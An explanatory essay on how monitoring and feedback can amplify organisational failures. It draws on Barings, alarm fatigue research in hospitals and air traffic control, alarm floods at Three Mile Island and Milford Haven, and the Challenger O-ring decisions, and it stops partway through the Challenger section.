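# Deviance amplification and error-amplifying decision traps: how monitoring and feedback can worsen organisational failures

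## Feedback that corrects and feedback that amplifies

Organisations count defects, audit accounts, investigate accidents and act on what they learn. This usually keeps small errors small, but sometimes it makes a failure larger. Criminologists speak of deviance amplification when punishing rule-breaking produces more of it, and organisation theorists write of vicious circles. "Error-amplifying decision trap" has no settled definition in either field. Here it describes cases in which an organisation's ordinary way of finding, judging and fixing problems makes a problem worse. All of these cases involve feedback, meaning that an action has effects that in turn change whatever prompted it.

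### The collapse of Barings

Barings, founded in 1762, was the oldest merchant bank in Britain when it failed on 26 February 1995. Three years earlier it had sent Nick Leeson, a clerk in its London office, to run the back office of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. A back office settles and records trades. Leeson passed the exchange's examinations, began trading later in 1992 and soon became general manager and head trader. Kuprianov recounts in *Derivatives Debacles* that Leeson still ran the back office after these promotions. Firms normally separate the two jobs so that the head of settlements can check the trader's records independently, but Leeson was checking his own.

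London thought Leeson was doing arbitrage, which meant buying a futures contract on one exchange and selling the same contract at a slightly higher price on another, so that the two sides cancelled each other's risk. Leeson was instead betting on the direction of the Japanese stock market. In July 1992 he had set up account 88888 and told his clerks to leave it out of their reports to London. The losses went into that account, and London received reports of large profits. Kuprianov's figures, from the official inquiry, show how the hidden loss grew.

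| Date | Cumulative hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2 million |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| 6 February 1995 | £253 million |
| Collapse, late February 1995 | £827 million |

*Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995) puts the total loss at £927 million, including the cost of closing the remaining positions, and the group's capital at about £350 million. Kuprianov gives shareholders' equity as £440 million. On either figure, Barings lost more than twice its capital.

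Most of the damage came at the end. At the start of 1995 Leeson held just over 1,000 futures contracts on the Nikkei, the main Japanese share index, and had sold some 71,000 options that would pay off only if the market stayed steady. On 17 January an earthquake struck Kobe. The index fell by more than 1,500 points over the next five days, his options lost £68 million, and he began buying Nikkei futures heavily. A recovery in early February won back much of the loss, but then the market fell again and he kept buying. By 23 February he had bought over 61,000 contracts, 49 per cent of all outstanding March contracts. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day.

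Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament on 18 July 1995 that the Board of Banking Supervision had been unable to determine Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone (Hansard, 1995). The Board's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) was published the same day. The trading record fits well with the view that Leeson raised his stakes to win back losses he had hidden. Clarke also said that London had advanced the money for the losses with no independent check on the requests. By the end, according to Kuprianov, Barings had committed £742 million to meet margin calls, the payments that an exchange demands from a trader whose positions are losing.

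A *deviation* is any departure of a result from its intended value, whether or not anyone is to blame. The £2 million loss at Barings at the end of 1992 was a deviation, and an honest trader could have made it. *Deviance* is a departure from a rule or accepted standard by people or organisations, such as Leeson's unauthorised trading and false reports. Either can occur without the other. For example, a trader who breaks his limits may still make a profit.

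In a *balancing loop*, which engineers call negative feedback, a deviation sets off effects that shrink it. At a bank with an independent back office, for example, a growing loss appears in the settlement records, managers see it and cut the trader's limits, and the loss stops growing. In an *amplifying loop*, or positive feedback, the effects enlarge the deviation. At Barings, Leeson's false profits grew along with his losses. The profits made him a star at the London office, which kept sending the money that let him take larger positions.

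### Counting the negative links

Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, gave a simple way to tell amplifying loops from balancing ones. In a diagram of the loop, an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it affects. The arrow is positive if the two quantities move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of negative arrows, including zero, is amplifying, and one with an odd number is balancing. Each negative arrow reverses the direction of the change, so an increase comes back as a decrease after one reversal and as an increase after two.

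Maruyama's diagram concerns the population of a city. In one loop, more people leave more garbage per area, which breeds more bacteria and causes more disease, and disease reduces the population. Only the last link is negative, so the loop counteracts changes in population. In another loop, more people bring modernisation, which improves sanitation. Better sanitation reduces bacteria and therefore disease, so the population rises further. This loop has two negative links, from sanitation to bacteria and from disease to population, so it amplifies changes.

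The fault in a simplified Barings can be found in the same way, by counting negative links. In a falling market, larger positions bring larger losses (positive). Larger losses should bring more concern in London (positive), more concern should bring less funding (negative), and less funding means smaller positions (positive). With one negative link, the loop balances. Leeson's control of the records reversed the second link, because the more he lost, the better the figures that London saw. That makes two negative links, so the loop amplifies. Reversing one link is enough to make supervision increase the losses, even if the reporting lines and the funding procedure stay unchanged. This simplified version leaves out the concern that margin calls did cause in London, and the possibility that a rising market would have turned the losses into gains.

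Counting the signs in a loop shows whether it amplifies or counteracts change, but not how strongly or quickly. Most systems contain both kinds of loop, and Maruyama held that a system's overall behaviour depends on the strength of each loop. He added that a balancing loop may settle down or oscillate, depending on how late and how large the counteraction is. A loop can also change type as conditions change. For example, capital increases investment and investment increases capital, until profits grow large enough for income tax to counteract this growth.

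Not every two-way relation forms a loop, either. Maruyama imagined an ironworks and a toolmaker that buy from each other but have plenty of other suppliers and customers. Neither firm's output depends on the other's, so a change in one firm's output does not come back to affect that firm. Anyone who claims to have found a vicious circle should therefore be able to explain how each link responds to the one before.

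### From cybernetics to vicious circles

Cybernetics, the science of self-regulating systems, had developed around thermostats, automatic steering and the control of body temperature. Maruyama complained that its practitioners had studied the loops that hold a system steady and neglected those that move it away from its starting point. He gives the example of a uniform agricultural plain where one farmer settles by chance at a certain spot. Others follow, someone opens a tool shop, and a village forms, which makes farming nearby more profitable and eventually grows into a city. The growth came from this loop rather than from the first farmer or any geographical advantage of the spot. Maruyama concluded that "similar conditions may result in dissimilar products", even in a world without chance.

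That conclusion matters to investigators because it means the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the size of its first cause. Leeson's hidden loss stood at £2 million for most of 1993 and began to rise sharply only in October. Amplification can also do good. Maruyama used it to explain how a modest, well-aimed push could start lasting economic development in a poor region. In a commentary dated December 1987, he recalled that he had cut the mathematics from an earlier article to write the paper, and that ten American journals rejected it.

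A year after Maruyama's paper, the British criminologist Leslie Wilkins described a loop of this kind in the treatment of crime in *Social Deviance* (1964). When a society becomes less tolerant, it defines more acts as crimes and takes more action against the people who commit them. Those people become more alienated and commit more crime, which lowers tolerance further. The loop has two negative links, one leading out of tolerance and one leading back into it, so by Maruyama's count it is amplifying. Wilkins added the authorities to the loop by treating their response to deviance as one of its causes. His loop is a model, however, and punishment may also deter crime, which would create a balancing loop alongside the amplifying one. Determining which is stronger requires evidence about how people behave under surveillance and sanction.

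Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, brought the arrows and signs into the study of organisations in the second edition of *The Social Psychology of Organizing* (1979). He was interested in both the causal maps in people's minds and the actual loops they were part of. He argued that managers get into trouble because they assume causation runs one way when cause and effect form a loop. A manager whose monitoring shows poor results may tighten control, then judge that decision by the next results. If the tighter control helped to make those results poor, a manager who assumes one-way causation will see a reason to tighten it again.

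Michael Masuch's "Vicious Circles in Organizations" (1985) then asked why intelligent people keep such circles going. In his account, they act to avoid an unwanted outcome, and their actions help bring it about. The pattern came from older studies of bureaucracy, in which managers who distrust their workers impose more rules and the workers respond by doing the minimum the rules require, which confirms the managers' distrust. Each side can justify its actions by what it sees the other do.

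Later field studies have found such circles in working organisations. *Vicious cycles in healthcare organization integration* followed a system of hospitals, clinics and a health insurance plan from its merger in 1994 until 2001. The researchers set out to study integration but ended up describing entrapment and disintegration, with vicious cycles that ran across several levels of the organisation. Although "amplifying" might suggest continued growth, the circle that Lalaounis and Nayak traced in a design firm, in *Dynamic stability*, became stable, with defence mechanisms among both staff and senior managers. Gotsi et al. (2026), in *Juggling paradoxical goals*, describe how a defence can reinforce itself when an organisation has two competing goals. People favour one goal, the pressure to meet the neglected goal grows, and they defend themselves against it again. Case studies like these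 show that vicious circles occur and can last for years, but not how common they are.

### Errors that belong to the organisation

In most of these accounts no single person is the cause, so we need to know when an error counts as organisational. Carroll, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Organizational Errors*, define organisational errors as actions by several participants that depart from the organisation's own rules and could harm the organisation. In the terms used above, this is deviance rather than deviation. The definition requires only potential harm, so an organisation can be committing an error for years before anything goes wrong.

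The summary of the work in The Field Guide's *Organizational Errors* includes a hospital case that illustrates the definition. In 2001 two infants at an affiliated hospital survived an overdose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The hospital then separated the different concentrations of the drug and trained staff to verify them. Five years later, over one weekend, five nurses independently gave six infants the same thousandfold overdose, and three of the infants died. Because five nurses made the same error, the cause probably lay in conditions they shared rather than in any one nurse. The summary's likely explanation is that the first fix prevented overdoses, and without them as a reminder, staff gradually stopped checking. If so, the fix's success weakened the balancing loop that had been preventing the error.

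The Field Guide lists error-corrective and error-amplifying feedback loops among the mechanisms that link the causes of organisational errors to their outcomes. It gives Barings as the standard case of amplification, in which errors compounded exponentially. The figures roughly support this. The hidden loss grew about elevenfold in 1993, despite the long flat stretch that year, then ninefold in 1994 and fourfold in the last eight weeks. Barings fits the definition less neatly than the hospital does, because one man produced the false reports. The organisational part of the error was in London, where several people and committees each failed to make a check they were responsible for.

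### The four steps of a monitoring loop

*Monitoring* means collecting information on how work is going to act on it. A monitoring loop has four steps: someone detects a deviation, interprets it, decides what to do and makes a correction. The correction changes the work, which affects what there is to detect next. An error at any step passes to the next.

Detection at Barings was better than the outcome suggests. According to Hansard, some information on Leeson's secret account was available in London, but nobody analysed it. People can overlook a warning that reaches them, particularly when earlier warnings have come to nothing.

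The failure of interpretation was clearer. London management generally believed that the money going to Singapore was being lent to clients, and did not ask why the bank had apparently lent more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. It also saw the extraordinary profits from a business it considered risk-free as a success, although they were an anomaly.

At the third step, the internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up running the back office, but Barings did not implement this. No one accepted responsibility for his activities throughout that year. An organisation is in a *decision trap* when its ordinary way of making decisions keeps it in an error and hides or defends that error.

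Correction can fail by being too large, too small or too late, and at Barings it came too late. On 6 February 1995 the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, flew to Singapore to look into the accounts. Singapore exchange officials told him they were worried about the size of the bank's positions. According to Kuprianov, Hawes assured them that Barings knew about the positions and could meet its obligations, because he believed that opposite positions in Osaka covered them. The clerk travelling with him found a discrepancy of US$190 million in one account and spent more than a week trying to get a meeting with Leeson. In the twenty days between their arrival and the collapse, the hidden loss more than tripled.

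## How false alarms make people stop responding to warnings

An organisation can receive a warning and still miss the problem, as Barings did, and false alarms make this more likely. A *false alarm* is a warning given when nothing is wrong, and after enough of them people tend to respond to alarms late or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff call a similar condition alarm fatigue. It can turn monitoring into an amplifying loop, because an organisation that has missed a warning often adds more warnings.

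### Hits, misses and the alarm threshold

An alarm system sorts cases into normal and critical, with four possible outcomes. When there is a real problem, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When nothing is wrong, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of real problems that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do.

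Most alarms sound when a measurement crosses a threshold. A heart monitor might sound when the pulse rises above 120 beats a minute, but some patients in danger have a slower pulse, and a healthy patient who has just climbed the stairs may have a faster one. Lowering the threshold therefore detects more patients in danger but also produces more false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the choice of threshold from the quality of the measurement. Its measure of quality is called d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average reading in problem cases and the average reading in normal cases, in standard deviations. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, then

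d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same. Raising d′ takes a better sensor or a better analysis of its readings.

Designers of safety equipment usually set the alarm threshold low, since a missed fire does more harm than a needless evacuation. That reasoning depends on people responding to each alarm in the same way, however many there are. But the people who answer alarms rarely know the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), they can learn from experience how often an alarm turns out to be true. This proportion, called the *alarm precision* or positive predictive value, is the number of hits divided by the number of all alarms. It depends on how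 common real problems are (the base rate) as well as on the equipment.

### Why most alarms are false when problems are rare

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 contain a real problem. Monitor A in the table detects 99 per cent of the problems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the normal cases. Because there are 99,900 normal cases, it raises 4,995 false alarms and only 99 true ones. Monitor B detects only 80 per cent of the problems, but it wrongly flags just 0.5 per cent of the normal cases.

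| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| True alarms | 99 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Alarm precision | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| Problems found if staff check every alarm | 99 | 80 |
| Problems found if staff check half the alarms | about 50 | 40 |

Monitor A finds more problems than Monitor B if staff check every alarm, but that takes 5,094 checks, and 98 in every 100 find nothing. If staff tire of this and check only half the alarms, they find about 50 problems. With Monitor B, they could check all of the roughly 580 alarms and find 80. To find 80 with Monitor A, they would have to check about 4,100 alarms.

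Monitor A nevertheless has the better sensor, with a d′ of about 4.0 against 3.4, but its threshold is too low. If its owner raised the threshold until it wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of normal cases, it would still detect about 92 of the 100 problems, assuming bell-shaped readings. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 100,000 cases were real problems, instead of 100, Monitor A would have a precision of 17 per cent at its original threshold.

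The example assumes that staff who check half the alarms choose them at random. An experienced nurse can often guess which alarms are real and would catch more of them than random checking would.

The base rate of deterioration depends on whether we count patients or minutes of monitoring. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* followed 1,529 ward patients on continuous monitoring, and 68 of them (4.4 per cent) died, needed emergency surgery or moved to intensive care. Deterioration was not especially rare among patients, but the equipment recorded about 10 million minutes of vital signs, and it has to assess readings as they arrive. Even a patient who will deteriorate spends many hours in a normal state, so a monitor that was wrong in only a small share of minutes would still sound a great many false alarms.

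### How a missed event leads to more alarms

Suppose nurses have learned that most alarms need no action, so they respond to alarms more slowly and skip some. Eventually they skip a real one and a patient is harmed. An inquiry finds that staff responded too late, so the hospital lowers the alarm threshold to give them more time, or adds another alarm as a backup. Either change produces more alarms, and because nearly all cases are normal, nearly all the new alarms are false. The share of alarms that are real falls again, which gives the nurses more reason to skip the next one.

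By Maruyama's method, a loop amplifies change if it has an even number of negative links, and this one has two. More missed events lead to more alarms (positive), more alarms lower precision (negative), lower precision weakens the response (positive), and a weaker response leads to more missed events (negative).

A balancing loop runs alongside it, because the lower threshold also detects problems that the old one missed. Which loop is stronger depends on how much the response weakens. The number of problems found is the number of true alarms multiplied by the share that staff check. If true alarms rise from 80 to 99, staff must still check at least 81 per cent of them, or the organisation will find fewer problems than it did with the old threshold.

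Managers can easily miss this in their own records. An inquiry into a missed alarm looks at one case in which the warning was true, so an earlier or louder warning looks like an improvement. The case doesn't include the thousands of false alarms that led staff to wait.

### Experiments on false alarms and trust

The psychologist Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the classic work on the false-alarm effect, studied it by threatening people with electric shocks. In one experiment, participants received three successive warnings, A, B and C, before the shock was due, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour, and he used this finding to design the next experiment, which put participants under time pressure.

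Later researchers dropped the shocks and varied the share of alarms that were true. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true and clearly slowed down at 25 per cent. Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that most participants roughly matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were true. Only about a tenth answered every alarm when most were true and none when most were false.

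Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of precision in a simulated chemical plant. Their alarm always detected 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. They varied its precision from 10 to 90 per cent by changing only how often faults occurred. In the first experiment, 56 students decided whether to send each flagged container for rework while also ordering chemicals, and they could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 decisions, students responded to about 16 per cent of alarms at 10 per cent precision, and to almost all of them at 70 and 90 per cent.

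Ignoring these alarms was often sensible. The students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a real problem or responded to a false alarm. If nine alarms in ten are false and nobody can tell which, ignoring all of them gives the most correct decisions and leaves more time for other work. The same habit can be dangerous in a plant or a hospital, where missing a real problem usually does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. But the experiment shows that a cry-wolf effect can occur without laziness or poor training.

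The results changed when Manzey and colleagues let another 80 students check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. No one in the two groups with the lowest precision ignored nearly all the alarms, and at 10 per cent precision the students responded correctly to 98 per cent of them. But they got less done on their other task. Students in the groups with a precision of 50 per cent or less completed about 61 chemical orders on average, compared with 75 when checking was impossible. In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of the alarms. Adding another task in a fourth experiment did affect the result, so the protection that checking gives depends on how busy people are.

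### False alarms compared with misses

For any given sensor, reducing false alarms means more misses, so a designer needs to know which error does more damage to the user's trust. Researchers divide this trust into *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is leaving things alone when it is silent. One might expect false alarms to weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance.

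Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the reading left a safe range. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm detected all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm.

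| Group | Average time to respond to a failure | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Alarm prone to false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Alarm prone to misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The students whose alarm detected every failure but also gave many false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, so they were not simply ignoring the alarm. They seem to have checked the gauge each time before answering. Even so, they agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

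False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. Their alarm never missed a failure, so while the alarm was silent these students should have been able to forget the gauge and concentrate on the joystick, but they tracked worse than students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is unreliable. They also point out that the group with false alarms heard more sounds than any other, which may have been distracting.

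In an earlier study with similar results, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. When false alarms were frequent, they looked more at the raw instrument readings and less at their other tasks, although the study was too small to be conclusive. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that early warnings helped people detect road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when the warnings were only 80 per cent reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings did not help. The two experiments also differed in how often hazards occurred, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

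Not every study found that false alarms harm a person's other work. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a traffic display with alerts while they did a tracking task similar to flying. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with them less and their tracking improved. Similarly, in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who ignored alarms got more of their other work done. The effect on other work probably depends on whether people double-check false alarms or ignore them.

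All of these experiments kept the alarm's settings fixed, so they tested how precision affects people's responses but left out the part of the feedback loop where an organisation adds alarms after a miss. Most also used students with little at stake, and failures happened far more often in the laboratory than most real failures do.

### The search for the effect in air traffic control

Air traffic control is a good place to study false alarms outside the laboratory, because computers warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close and many of these warnings are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that at the US centres handling aircraft en route between airports, 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic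 controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a system in West African upper airspace produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report on data from en route centres, approach control and towers, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, though many of the alerts were very brief. An unanswered alert is evidence of a cry-wolf effect only if the danger was real and the controller had not already dealt with it.

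Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar tracks to work out which of 495 conflict alerts were true and how controllers responded to them. They found that 45 per cent of the alerts were false, with the rate ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across centres. A cry-wolf effect would have led controllers at the centres with the most false alerts to miss more true alerts or respond to them later, but the researchers found no evidence of either. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

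In the conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts from five facilities. They found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

One likely reason is that controllers watch the aircraft themselves and can see whether an alert makes sense, much as the students in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues could check their alarms. Conflicts that were harder to visualise made controllers depend more on the alerting system. Precision was also fairly high, since more than half the alerts were true. The result is good evidence that false alarms do not always stop people from responding, but it does not show how controllers would behave if only two alerts in 315 were true.

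### Counts from hospitals and security teams

Hospital monitors have much lower precision. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of studies in intensive care, reports that about 72 to 99 per cent of alarms were irrelevant or needed no action in earlier observational studies, and up to 94 per cent in more recent reviews. Not all of these are false alarms in the strict sense. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, the international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration. An alarm can therefore be true but not actionable, as when a monitor correctly detects a brief drop in oxygen that ends without treatment. Such alarms affect a busy nurse in much the same way as false ones, because in both cases the trip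 to the bedside achieves nothing.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, with a median of 9,993 per baby. Because 87 per cent of all alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, many would have ended before a nurse could reach the cot. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* recorded about 396,000 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. Around 85 per cent were technical alarms, which concern the equipment rather than the patient's condition. At the urban hospital, this came to 18 alarms per nurse per hour.

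The Swedish study also measured how quickly staff confirmed the clinical alarms. The median was 11 seconds for the more urgent alarms and 132 seconds for the less urgent ones. In hours with a hundred more alarms, staff took less than a second longer to confirm the more urgent alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm the less urgent ones. Alarms are more frequent when a department is busy, so some of the delay may come from the workload rather than the alarms.

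Evidence that alarm fatigue kills patients is weaker than evidence that there are too many alarms. According to *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, linked poor alarm management to patient deaths in a 2013 alert and then made alarm safety a national goal. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, attributes 566 alarm-related deaths in American databases to alarm fatigue. Databases of this kind collect reported cases, so they cannot show how many of the patients would have lived with fewer false alarms, or how many others survived because an alarm sounded.

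Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and they can usually override a warning with a click. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. An override may be correct, for example when the doctor knows about the interaction and has already arranged blood tests. The rate therefore shows how often clinicians thought an alert was not worth following, but finding out how often they were wrong requires reviewing the cases.

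Schneier argued in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016) that false positives can wear down a computer security team's diligence and make the team complacent. He offered this as a professional judgement, without counts of alerts or missed attacks.

### Alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

Even accurate alarms can hinder operators. When a large plant breaks down, one fault disturbs many connected parts, each of which may have its own alarm. Operators then face an alarm flood, in which most alarms are triggered by the fault's consequences and few help to find the fault itself.

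On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission that investigated the accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A light on the panel suggested that the valve had closed, though it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was high enough to suggest a leak, but the operators discounted the reading because the pipe had been running hot for some time and they had come to accept this anomaly as normal.

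The flood of alarms was one of several causes of the accident at Three Mile Island. The misleading light and the operators' training would have made the fault hard to recognise even with few alarms sounding.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, described a similar flood of alarms in its 1997 report on the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. After a lightning storm disturbed the plant on the morning of 24 July 1994, a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. About five hours after the storm, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, one every 2.4 seconds. The regulator found that there were too many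 alarms and that the company had ranked them poorly. It recommended that companies limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and make the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish.

### What happens when organisations reduce alarms

The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of British industrial companies. It treats an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation, and up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the upset limit. The guide covers industrial plants, not hospitals, but nurses at the urban Swedish hospital received alarms at an average of three times its limit for normal operation.

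Designers can limit the number of alarms from the start. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for an AI warning system in critical care, suggests that clinicians and developers agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, the software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5 per cent of scores set off an alert, there are six alerts a day, and at 20 per cent precision about five of them need no action. If staff will accept no more than two alerts a day and need at least one in three to be useful, at most 1.7 per cent of scores can set off an alert, and precision must be at least 33 per cent.

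A budget like this protects the staff's attention, but a system could keep to it and still miss most of the patients who need help. Two alerts a day at one-third precision means two useful alerts every three days. Whether that is enough depends on how many patients are deteriorating, so the unit also needs to track those who set off no alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital data systems, notes that customised software and changes to a ward's routines can reduce the number of alarms from existing monitors, but that this is no improvement if important signals arrive later or nurses have to do more monitoring by hand. The review also warns against using studies of bedside monitors as direct evidence about alerts in record systems, because the two differ in urgency and in who controls the settings.

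Ranking alarms by urgency may help staff respond to the most serious ones even when there are many alarms. The Swedish figures fit this, since responses to urgent alarms hardly slowed as the total rose, but they don't come from an experiment that assigned departments to different systems. Ranking works only if few alarms get the top rank. Grouping related alarms, so that one fault produces one message, would have addressed the floods of alarms at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven more directly. However, designers must know in advance which alarms belong together, and a wrong grouping could hide a second fault.

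Another possible remedy is to make alerts harder to dismiss, which Strom and colleagues (2010) tested in a randomised trial. Their alert nearly blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Doctors who received the alert dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent in the comparison group. However, the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients who urgently needed one of the drugs received it late.

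## How repeated anomalies come to be accepted as normal

People can attend to every warning and still make the wrong decision. Before both of NASA's space shuttle disasters, engineers had repeatedly found, recorded and analysed the fault that would destroy the shuttle, but each time a formal review cleared the next flight. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces both accidents to the *normalisation of deviance*, the process by which a group comes to treat a repeated anomaly or breach as acceptable.

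### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two booster rockets were built from stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first. On that flight, both rings failed in one joint of the right-hand booster.

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings, so any erosion was a deviation. Engineers found signs of erosion on the primary rings in 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

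In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan showed that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, dealt with this erosion in a recurring sequence. Engineers found an anomaly, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They then judged later flights against the damage they had accepted, and when the damage on a flight exceeded that baseline, the sequence began again. The main steps appear in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident.

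| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 1.3 mm deep | They blamed holes in the protective putty, and flights continued |
| February 1984 | More erosion | They calculated that erosion could reach 2.3 mm at most, and a test ring had sealed with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Gas leaked past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | They judged this undesirable but acceptable |
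| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 4.3 mm and failed to seal, and its backup eroded too | NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for each flight |

The 1984 conclusion rested on a calculation. If a ring could lose 2.4 mm and still seal, and erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, there was a thin margin. But the calculation assumed that gas would damage the rings only in the way engineers had already seen. According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol understood why the anomalies were happening. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected that the rings were never meant to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong and nobody could infer safety from it.

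NASA's system for tracking anomalies made the problem worse. As Vaughan recounts, the Commission found that it flagged only anomalies that were not already in its database. Once engineers had accepted a certain amount of damage, the system no longer flagged similar damage on later flights.

This is an amplifying loop by Maruyama's method because it has two negative links. Flying with more erosion produced more safe returns despite damage (positive), safe returns lowered perceived risk (negative), and lower perceived risk led NASA to accept more erosion (negative). There was also a balancing loop, since more erosion gave engineers more reason to redesign the joint. Thiokol began a redesign in 1985, but the shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

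One of the safety checks may have increased the erosion. Before launch, technicians pressurised the space between the two rings to see whether they sealed. NASA raised the test pressure so that the putty could not hide a leak, but the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings in flight. Among the first nine flights, the Commission found only one with damage to the type of joint that failed on *Challenger*. It found such damage much more often after NASA raised the pressure in early 1984. NASA also changed the putty in those years, so the pressure may not account for the whole increase.

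### Mixed, weak and routine signals

In hindsight, the table looks like a steady progression towards disaster. Vaughan argues that it looked different to the engineers at the time, partly because the shuttle was an experimental vehicle and many of its parts had anomalies on every mission, so an anomaly alone was no reason for alarm.

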